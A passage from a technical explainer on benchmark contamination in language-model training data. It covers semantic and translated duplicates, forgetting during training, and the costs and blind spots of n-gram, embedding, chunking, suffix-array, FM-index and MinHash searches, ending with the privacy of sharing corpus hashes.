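| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
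| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones, and accuracy rose as much on unseen items as on seen ones. The model had no copy of the unseen stories, so it can't have memorised their answers. It seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle. Part of the gain also came from using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the worked solutions in the training data. In a shorter run on exact duplicates, accuracy reached 87.1% with its solutions and 82.5% with those of a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini.

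The flat control score for MuSR is weak evidence of shallow generalisation. The control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored barely above random guessing. When a model can solve hardly any of the problems, its score may not rise even if its reasoning improves.

Paraphrases barely raised scores on ZebraLogic. When the researchers also shuffled the clues and changed their subject matter, accuracy fell to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones weren't new to it.

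Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, which was more than they raised the score on MBPP itself. The model had therefore probably become better at short programming tasks in general.

Similar subject matter alone doesn't explain the gains. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts closest to the test items barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%.

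### A more realistic dose

About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates of a given MBPP problem, which gives a natural rate of

$$0.001 \times 0.4 = 0.0004$$

or 4 in 10,000. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced this rate with 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. They replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. For comparison, they also trained on a clean set and on a set with four exact copies of each question. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was:

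| Model | Seen items, clean / semantic / exact | Unseen items, clean / semantic / exact |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 / 69.4 / 75.5 | 51.0 / 62.4 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 73.6 / 99.2 | 59.0 / 68.9 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 77.6 / 100.0 | 63.3 / 74.7 / 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain, because the model showed no gain on unseen items after five passes and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse.

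The dose is realistic only in its rate of duplicates, which comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks recur throughout code. MuSR had no natural duplicates. Duplicates made up 5% of the training set, and the model saw each one ten times. The rate is also uncertain. According to an appendix, each MBPP problem had tens to about a hundred duplicates among some 350 million texts, which would make the rate more than a thousand times lower. But the judge read at most 500 candidates per problem in each search, so it could not have found many more.

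### How well models memorise edited copies

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* measures something narrower, which is how much an edited copy helps a model memorise the original wording. The researchers added 100-token texts and edited copies of them to the training data of four small models. They then tested how easily they could tell from a model's output probabilities that it had seen the original. The result is expressed as

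$$\rho = \frac{\text{exact copies that would have the same effect}}{\text{edited copies in the training data}}$$

so an edited copy with ρ = 0.5 is worth half an exact one.

| Change to the text | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs in reverse order | about 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

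N-gram filters can miss copies that matter. Replacing ten evenly spaced tokens can leave no unchanged run longer than nine tokens, so a 13-gram filter would find nothing in a copy worth about 0.6 of an exact one. Such copies are common in SlimPajama, a web corpus whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits.

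Wording mattered much more than meaning. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives gave a ρ of 0.65, and replacing them with random tokens still gave 0.54. Paraphrases had a larger effect when they shared more 4-grams with the original. The study continued training small existing models, so larger models might retain more of the meaning.

This doesn't contradict the MuSR results, since a model can learn to solve a problem without memorising its text. It may also help explain why the models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on exact copies of MATH lost their advantage when the wording changed. Those models were small and had memorised text, whereas Olmo 3 was larger and learned from worked solutions.

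### Forgetting

A copy seen early in a long training run may have no effect by the end. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter.

At one Chinchilla, even a few copies had a large effect. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52% on questions it had not seen, 68% on those it had seen four times and 82% on those it had seen 12 times. This effect is much larger than the one Schaeffer and colleagues found with ten copies of MATH. One likely reason is that these questions only required the model to pick the right option, while MATH requires it to write a solution.

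Longer training weakened the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies spread through the data added 18 points at two Chinchillas and nothing measurable at 15. In another run, all the copies came between the first and second Chinchilla, and five Chinchillas later the model no longer did better on the copied questions, even those it had seen 144 times.

A larger model, OLMo-7B, gained 17 points on average from four copies of each question. It lost 87% of that gain over the next 13% of its remaining training.

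One cause is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. What remains at step t₂ of an update made at step t₁ is

$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ sets the strength of the decay. Models in the experiments forgot even faster than this. From the formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

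Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, so a few early copies may do little to raise scores. But copies on the web are scattered through a corpus, and questions spaced evenly through training had the strongest effect in these experiments. Post-training data comes last, so models have little time to forget any copies in it, and Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates there as well. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies, so it is unknown whether models forget semantic duplicates as quickly.

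### Translated questions

A translation usually shares little with the original except numbers and names, so n-gram filters have almost nothing to match. Yang and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 models on MMLU with only the questions translated into Chinese, and the models scored 91.1 and 93.7 on the English test. When the answer options were translated too, the models scored 74.3 and 80.9, still well above their scores before this training.

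*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes continued pretraining of two multilingual models on translated test sets of MMLU and two other benchmarks. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four open models all improved on the English version of MMLU when trained on increasing amounts of benchmark data in Arabic.

Only 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1.0% of the MBPP ones in Olmo 3's data were in another human language. The share could be much higher in corpora built by machine translation. *MultiSynt/MT* presents a corpus of about 4.8 trillion tokens translated from English web pages into 36 languages. One leaked English question could therefore appear in it 36 more times.

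The developers released the corpus without decontaminating it because they considered the risk low. They did search the English source for n-grams of 8 to 13 words, and flagged 34,969 of about 155 million documents. Removing those documents made no consistent difference to a small model, but that model was trained on the English text, not the translations. The developers also excluded any matching n-gram that occurred ten times or more, so they could have missed the most widely copied questions.

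If a corpus links each translation to its English source, a developer can filter the English documents and then delete every translation of a flagged one. That doesn't work for questions that people translated themselves. A developer could index an existing translation of the benchmark, but an n-gram filter would find only copies that used nearly the same words as that translation.

### The cost and errors of searching by meaning

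An embedding search can find paraphrases and translations, but it takes much more compute than n-gram matching. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors, or about 384 processor-hours, to embed their 260 gigabytes. At that rate, if a token averages four bytes, all 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining data would take about 35,000 processor-hours, and a corpus of 22 trillion tokens would take about 130,000. A large developer could supply that much compute. The part of the *MultiSynt/MT* translation done by language models took 3.1 million processor-hours, on older A100s. These embedding estimates exclude the judge's work, which involves reading up to 500 pairs for each test item.

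Embeddings alone produce too many false alarms. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* compares cybersecurity benchmarks with common fine-tuning datasets. For CyberMetric-500, embedding similarity flagged 28.0% of the items in one dataset and 33.2% in another. After a language model checked the matches, only 0.6% and 2.2% remained. Texts about cybersecurity share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones can have similar embeddings.

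Changing the similarity threshold doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited MMLU's abstract algebra questions but missed rewritten sociology questions. At 0.4, the search flagged many unrelated algebra questions. In Olmo 3's data, only 60 to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

Adding GPT-4 as a judge after an embedding search greatly improves detection of rewritten and translated copies. Yang and colleagues tested several methods on pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects, half of them rewritten copies and half random pairs. The combined method had F1 scores of at least 0.94 for both English rewrites and Chinese translations. The 10-gram filter scored 0. One English embedding model scored at least 0.8 on the rewrites but no more than 0.18 on the translations.

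But a search by meaning can also miss copies that string matching finds. The cybersecurity report includes a dataset that was built partly from benchmark questions. For one of those benchmarks, exact matching found 33.4% of the items in the dataset, while the embedding search with a judge found 10.2%. A developer who replaced an n-gram filter with this kind of search could therefore miss some exact copies.

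A small specialised model could make judging cheaper. Spiesberger and colleagues trained one on their MBPP labels, and it found 89% of the duplicates in a test set while wrongly flagging 0.7% of the other pairs. That is accurate enough for checking likely candidates but not for comparing a test item with every training text. If only 4 texts in 10,000 were duplicates and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the texts it flagged would not be duplicates.

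### Should a semantic duplicate count as contamination?

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that an exact copy, a paraphrase and the source document behind a question all raise scores, but through different mechanisms and by different amounts.

Yang and colleagues argue that reworded questions should count as contamination because they distort scores, but they don't settle the harder case of questions that share only their structure. One GSM8K test question gives Emil's age and asks for the combined ages of his father and brother, and a training question has the same structure with different names and numbers. A model that trains on the second question might learn only that pattern, or it might learn some algebra.

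Spiesberger and colleagues count much looser matches as duplicates. Most of their CodeForces duplicates are different problems that the same algorithm solves, such as the standard textbook method for finding the largest sum within a list. If only rewordings and translations counted, including translations into another programming language, about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would remain.

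They also discuss the more basic objection that developers may want models to train on every common task, because a model that writes useful programs is still useful if it has seen similar ones before. They accept this, but reply that a benchmark score then no longer measures how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, and that developers should say so.

This seems right, so the answer depends on what a score is supposed to measure. If the question is whether a model can write simple Python functions, it matters little that the model learned from similar ones. The same overlap would undermine a claim that the model can work out new algorithms.

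Deleting all semantic duplicates of a benchmark like MBPP might also require a developer to remove up to 10% of the training examples, many of them ordinary code. This figure comes from an estimated rate of 4 in 10,000 training examples for each of the 257 test problems. Spiesberger and colleagues instead recommend reporting a related control benchmark next to each main one. The model should score well above chance on the control.

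## When is content-defined chunking worth using on a pretraining corpus?

Content-defined chunking is most useful for comparing two collections that are both too large to index in full. It may also suit a company that wants to share hashes of a private corpus, because chunk hashes reveal less than n-gram hashes. It has no advantage over n-gram matching in ordinary decontamination, because all the n-grams in the benchmarks fit into a few gigabytes of memory.

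### What each index would cost

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and each hash takes up 8 bytes. The table compares four ways of indexing it, using 8-grams for the first three:

| What the index keeps | Size | Shared run that is certain to match |
|---|---|---|
| Every n-gram hash | 80 TB | 8 tokens |
| Winnowed hashes, w = 20 | 7.6 TB | 27 tokens |
| One hash every 16 tokens | 5 TB | 23 tokens, if the program checks every position in the other text |
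| Chunk hashes, 16 tokens per chunk on average | 5 TB | none |

These sizes cover only the hashes. Recording which document each hash came from could double them.

Chunks take less space than winnowed hashes here only because there are fewer of them. With w = 31, winnowing would also need 5 TB, and it would find every shared run of 38 tokens. A run of that length has about a 70% chance of containing a whole chunk, even if the program decides each cut from a single token. Some of those chunks would be only two or three tokens long.

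Benchmarks are tiny compared with pretraining corpora. If 200 benchmarks have 10,000 items each and an item has 100 tokens, they contain 200 million tokens, and all their n-gram hashes take up about 1.6 GB. Winnowing would reduce this to about 150 MB and chunking to 100 MB, but neither is necessary because a laptop can hold 1.6 GB. Winnowing would also raise the length of the shortest copied passage that is guaranteed to be detected from 8 tokens to 27.

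A developer can therefore keep every benchmark hash in memory and scan the corpus once. Olsen and colleagues' winnowing tool takes about 0.15 seconds to fingerprint a million characters on one processor core. At that speed, and with four characters per token, 10 trillion tokens would take about 1,700 core-hours, or 13 hours on 128 cores. Keeping only some hashes, chosen by their content, wouldn't save much of this time, because the program has to compute each hash before deciding whether to keep it.

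### Do developers use chunking for decontamination?

No published pretraining pipeline appears to decontaminate its data with content-defined chunking based on a rolling hash. The closest method is probably Paloma's, which compares whole paragraphs.

Recent filters, such as *K2-Horizon*'s, still compare n-grams. *Legal-R1* (2026), which describes a legal reasoning model, uses a "fingerprint library", but the library consists of exact 20-grams from the benchmarks. The filter checks each source text before a language model writes training questions from it. Checking only the finished questions could miss one that paraphrased a contaminated source.

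Allen Institute for AI's *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the page for the Python edition of decon, lists settings such as n-gram size and score threshold, but none for chunks. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, also removed documents by n-gram overlap, although they had built a much more flexible search engine. Their language model predicts the next word by looking for matching text in its training data, so it could have copied that word from any test document left there.

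Hugging Face already cuts the datasets it stores into content-defined chunks, but developers can't reuse the chunk hashes to find test questions because a 64 KiB chunk holds roughly 11,000 words of English, making it much longer than a typical test question.

### Searching for text of any length

An n-gram index works for only one value of n, but a suffix array can find a passage of any length. The array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of "how many sheep" are next to each other. A program can count them by finding the first and last and subtracting their places in the list.

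Lee and colleagues used suffix arrays to remove repeated passages from training data. Liu and colleagues adapted Lee's code for infini-gram, which stores each token in 2 bytes and uses another 5 for its entry in the suffix array. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on a machine with 128 processors. At 7 bytes per token, an index of 10 trillion tokens would take 70 TB, including the text itself, which is less than the 80 TB needed to store every n-gram hash.

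A suffix array could also measure contamination by the longest run that a question shares with the corpus, the metric that worked best in the ConTAM study. Infini-gram can already find the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in its data. Repeating this search at each word of a question would find the longest shared run.

Looking up every benchmark n-gram this way is slow, though. Infini-gram takes up to 20 milliseconds on average to count an n-gram, so counting 200 million of them one after another could take 46 days. Yoneda and colleagues built a search engine that arranges its suffix array so that each exact lookup reads the disk only once. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of lookups took at most 0.34 milliseconds, which would cut the total to about 19 hours. But its index takes up 21.6 TB, more than three times as much as the text.

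Other researchers have used Elasticsearch, a general search engine that records the documents and positions where each word occurs. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) used it to search ten corpora totalling more than 35 TB and found benchmark data in several, including parts of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports an index of about 600 GB for a 363 GB dataset. Its system also supports approximate matching, which can find words with typing errors.

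### How infini-gram mini compresses the index

Xu and colleagues made their index smaller than the corpus with an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search DNA. It starts from the same sorted list as a suffix array. Here is the list for "sheep", with the letter that comes before each entry:

| Text from this position on | Letter before it |
|---|---|
| eep | h |
| ep | e |
| heep | s |
| p | e |
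| sheep | none |

To look for "hee", the program works backwards from the last letter:

1. Two entries start with "e". The letters before them are "h" and "e".
2. One of those letters is "e", so "ee" occurs once, at the start of "eep".
3. The letter before "eep" is "h", so "hee" also occurs once.

The program does this by counting letters in the right-hand column, so it doesn't need to store the left-hand one. The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus.

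The right-hand column can be compressed by giving common letters shorter codes. The program also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array to locate matches, and it can rebuild the original text from the index. For 45.6 TB of text, the index took 20.1 TB, or 44% of the text's size. Building it took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, though 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours.

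At the same ratio, an index of 10 trillion tokens would take about 18 TB. That is only 2.4 times the size of the winnowed hashes, and the index finds exact matches of any length.

The disadvantage is that long strings are slow to count. Counting how often a string of up to ten characters appears takes at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters takes 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline. Xu and colleagues tested at most 1,000 items from each benchmark.

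### What infini-gram mini found

The table shows the percentage of items in some of the 24 benchmarks that are "dirty", meaning that at least 80% of their 50-character windows appear in the corpus. The last two columns cover successive web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January crawl | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
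| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rates can differ greatly from one crawl to the next, so a clean result for one is weak evidence that another is clean. Many of the SQuAD matches may be copies of Wikipedia articles, because the test looked for the benchmark's reading passages, which come from Wikipedia. The 10% for AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30.

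A language model then sorted the dirty items by what the matching pages contained. In the January crawl, 30.2% of the dirty items appeared without the correct answer, compared with 10.9% in DCLM-baseline. Between 1% and about 3% were false matches, mostly very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

The search is case-sensitive and requires exact text, so the true rates are probably higher.

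### Why MinHash misses a question inside a long page

MinHash, a standard method for finding near-identical documents, compares two documents by the n-grams they have in common. It estimates their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of different n-grams in both documents together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The program hashes every n-gram in each document and keeps only the smallest hash, called the min-hash. If hashes are random, every n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest one. The min-hashes agree exactly when that n-gram is in both, so

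$$P(\text{min-hashes agree}) = J(A,B)$$

The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the share of min-hashes that agree is its estimate of J.

A 50-word question has 43 8-grams, and a 1,000-word web page that includes it has 993, counting those 43. Their similarity is 43/993, or about 4%, even though the page contains the whole question.

Programs rarely compare every pair of documents. One common arrangement computes 100 min-hashes per document and divides them into 20 groups of five. It compares two documents only if they agree on all five min-hashes in at least one group, which happens with probability

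$$1 - (1 - J^5)^{20}$$

This is more than 99.9% for documents with a similarity of 0.8, and about 3 in a million for the question and the web page.

Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more of these copies, but Wang and colleagues warn that it could also remove otherwise unique documents that share a little text. An n-gram filter avoids this problem by dividing the amount of matched text by the length of the question, so a page that contains the whole question scores 100%.

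### Near-duplicate passages

MinHash can find short copies if it compares passages instead of whole documents. This is difficult because a page of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 passages. *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) solves this by grouping passages that have the same min-hash.

Here the program hashes single tokens instead of n-grams. In the paper's example, the text has 17 tokens and the program ignores passages shorter than t = 5 tokens:

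1. The 13th token has the smallest hash. Every passage that includes it has that min-hash, so the program stores them all as one group.
2. It cuts the text at that token. Only four tokens remain on the right, so it ignores them.
3. Among the twelve tokens on the left, the 6th has the smallest hash. The program stores a second group and cuts there.
4. It continues until every remaining piece is shorter than five tokens.

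This produces five groups, which cover all 91 passages of five or more tokens. For a text of n different tokens, the average number of groups is

$$2\,\frac{n+1}{t+1} - 1$$

This is close to content-defined chunking, since the hashes determine where to cut. But each group also includes the passages that cross the cut, so the program can't miss a copy because it was split between two chunks.

To search, the program computes the query's min-hashes with k different hash functions and reports every passage that matches at least a chosen share of them. The paper proves that the search finds all such passages. The search can still miss some similar passages, because the share of matching min-hashes is only an estimate of similarity. With 32 hash functions and a threshold of 0.8, a passage with a true similarity of 0.9 would be reported about 96% of the time.

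This method can find some edited copies that n-gram filters miss, because it ignores word order and tolerates replacements. "How many sheep are left if a farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9?" has a similarity of 12/13, or 92%, to the original farmer question. Replacing "sells" with "loses" gives 11/13, or 85%. Neither version shares a 13-gram with the original. However, a similar question in which the farmer has 40 sheep and sells 12 would still score 71%. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) extends the approach to a measure that can weight some words more than others.

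The index is very large. Peng and colleagues needed about 100 GB per hash function to index passages of at least 100 tokens in the Pile. With 32 hash functions, the index would take up 3.2 TB, almost four times the size of the corpus. For 10 trillion tokens, it would take up about 100 TB, and allowing shorter passages would make it larger still.

A developer who already had the benchmarks could avoid storing this index. The min-hashes of two million test items would take only about half a gigabyte, and the program could form each document's groups as it read the corpus. But each min-hash comes from a single token, so common words would produce many candidates to check.

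### Indexing a corpus before the benchmarks exist

If a model's developer still has the corpus, the simplest way to check it for items from benchmarks created after training is to scan it again. This would take about 1,700 core-hours at the speed estimated above. Building infini-gram mini's index for the same corpus would take about 130,000 processor-hours, roughly the same as 80 scans.

An index makes more sense if many people want to look up a few questions each, or if the developer can't keep the whole corpus. Xu and colleagues use theirs for a public bulletin of contamination rates that anyone can add a benchmark to, and they plan to keep indexing new web crawls. Olsen and colleagues plan to publish fingerprint indexes for collections such as Common Crawl. Their tool took about 0.45 seconds to check a text against 50.7 million web pages.

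Chunking is a poor choice here because only the corpus needs a smaller index. A new benchmark is short enough to search at every position, so the developer can use a fixed grid on the corpus, as Data Portraits does. In the table of costs, the grid takes the same 5 TB as the chunk hashes, and it guarantees a match for any shared run of 23 tokens.

### Comparing two very large collections

If both collections have trillions of tokens, a developer may want to store fewer hashes for each. Fixed grids on both sides would miss most shifted copies, so the program has to use the content to choose which hashes to keep or where to cut. Looking up every position of one corpus in a suffix array of the other isn't practical, because ten trillion lookups at 0.34 milliseconds each would take more than a century on one machine.

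With chunks, the program can sort the two lists of hashes and read them side by side, or send equal hashes to the same machine to count them. Two 5 TB lists of 64-bit hashes would produce only about 21,000 matches by chance.

Unlike winnowed n-grams, chunks don't overlap, which makes them more practical for measuring or removing shared text. Every token belongs to exactly one chunk, so a developer can add up the lengths of the matching chunks to estimate how much text the collections share, or delete those chunks without working out where overlapping matches begin and end. Winnowing is still better for finding short shared passages because it guarantees that any exact match at or above a chosen length will be detected.

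The same counting works within one corpus, where suffix arrays have a weakness. Developers usually split a large corpus into parts, or shards, before building the arrays, so a deduplication program never compares copies in different shards. (This does no harm when searching for a known question, because the program can search every shard and add up the results.)

Wang and colleagues calculate the effect for a program that deletes any passage with another copy in the same shard. If C copies fall at random into N shards, the expected share that survives is

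$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 56 shards, 98% of passages with two copies would survive. A passage with 200 copies would have between five and six left on average. Chunk hashing can count all copies wherever they are, so the developer can choose how many to keep. Wang and colleagues delete more copies of long or very common chunks, which are often page templates, and fewer copies of short or rare ones.

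### Sharing hashes of a private corpus

Olsen and colleagues note that AI companies have been reluctant to reveal their training data, often because they fear lawsuits. A company could instead publish hashes of its corpus, so that others could check for benchmark questions without seeing the text. The owner of a secret benchmark could also give a company hashes of the questions.

But anyone who already has a text can hash it in the same way and test whether the corpus contains it. This test is meant for benchmark questions, but it would also let an author check whether the corpus contains their book, or let someone test guesses about private information, such as by trying every possible phone number in a known sentence.

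Overlapping n-grams reveal more. Suppose someone has the hashes of all the 8-grams in the farmer question and knows its first eight words, "a farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9". They can drop the first word, add each word from a 50,000-word vocabulary to the end in turn, and check which resulting 8-gram has a hash in the list. This gives the next word, "how", and repeating the process gives the rest of the question after at most 250,000 attempts in total.

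Karp-Rabin hashes are even worse, because an attacker who knows the base and the modulus doesn't need to know any of the text to recover it. Each hash can be computed from the previous hash, the character that leaves the window and the character that enters it. With 27 possible characters, there are only 729 pairs to try at each step. If the modulus is large, usually only the correct pair produces another hash in the list, so the attacker learns both characters.

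Chunk hashes are harder to attack in this way. If one strong hash covered the whole farmer question, someone who knew the first eight words would have to guess the other five together, which could take about 3 × 10²³ attempts. A language model could make much better guesses, so chunk hashes protect unusual text better than predictable text. Their drawback is that a benchmark question would match only if it contained a whole chunk.

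Adding a secret key to the hash function would stop outsiders from testing texts, but anyone with the key could still test them. The company could instead keep the index, answer queries itself, and limit how many texts each person tests, but outsiders would then have to trust its answers.
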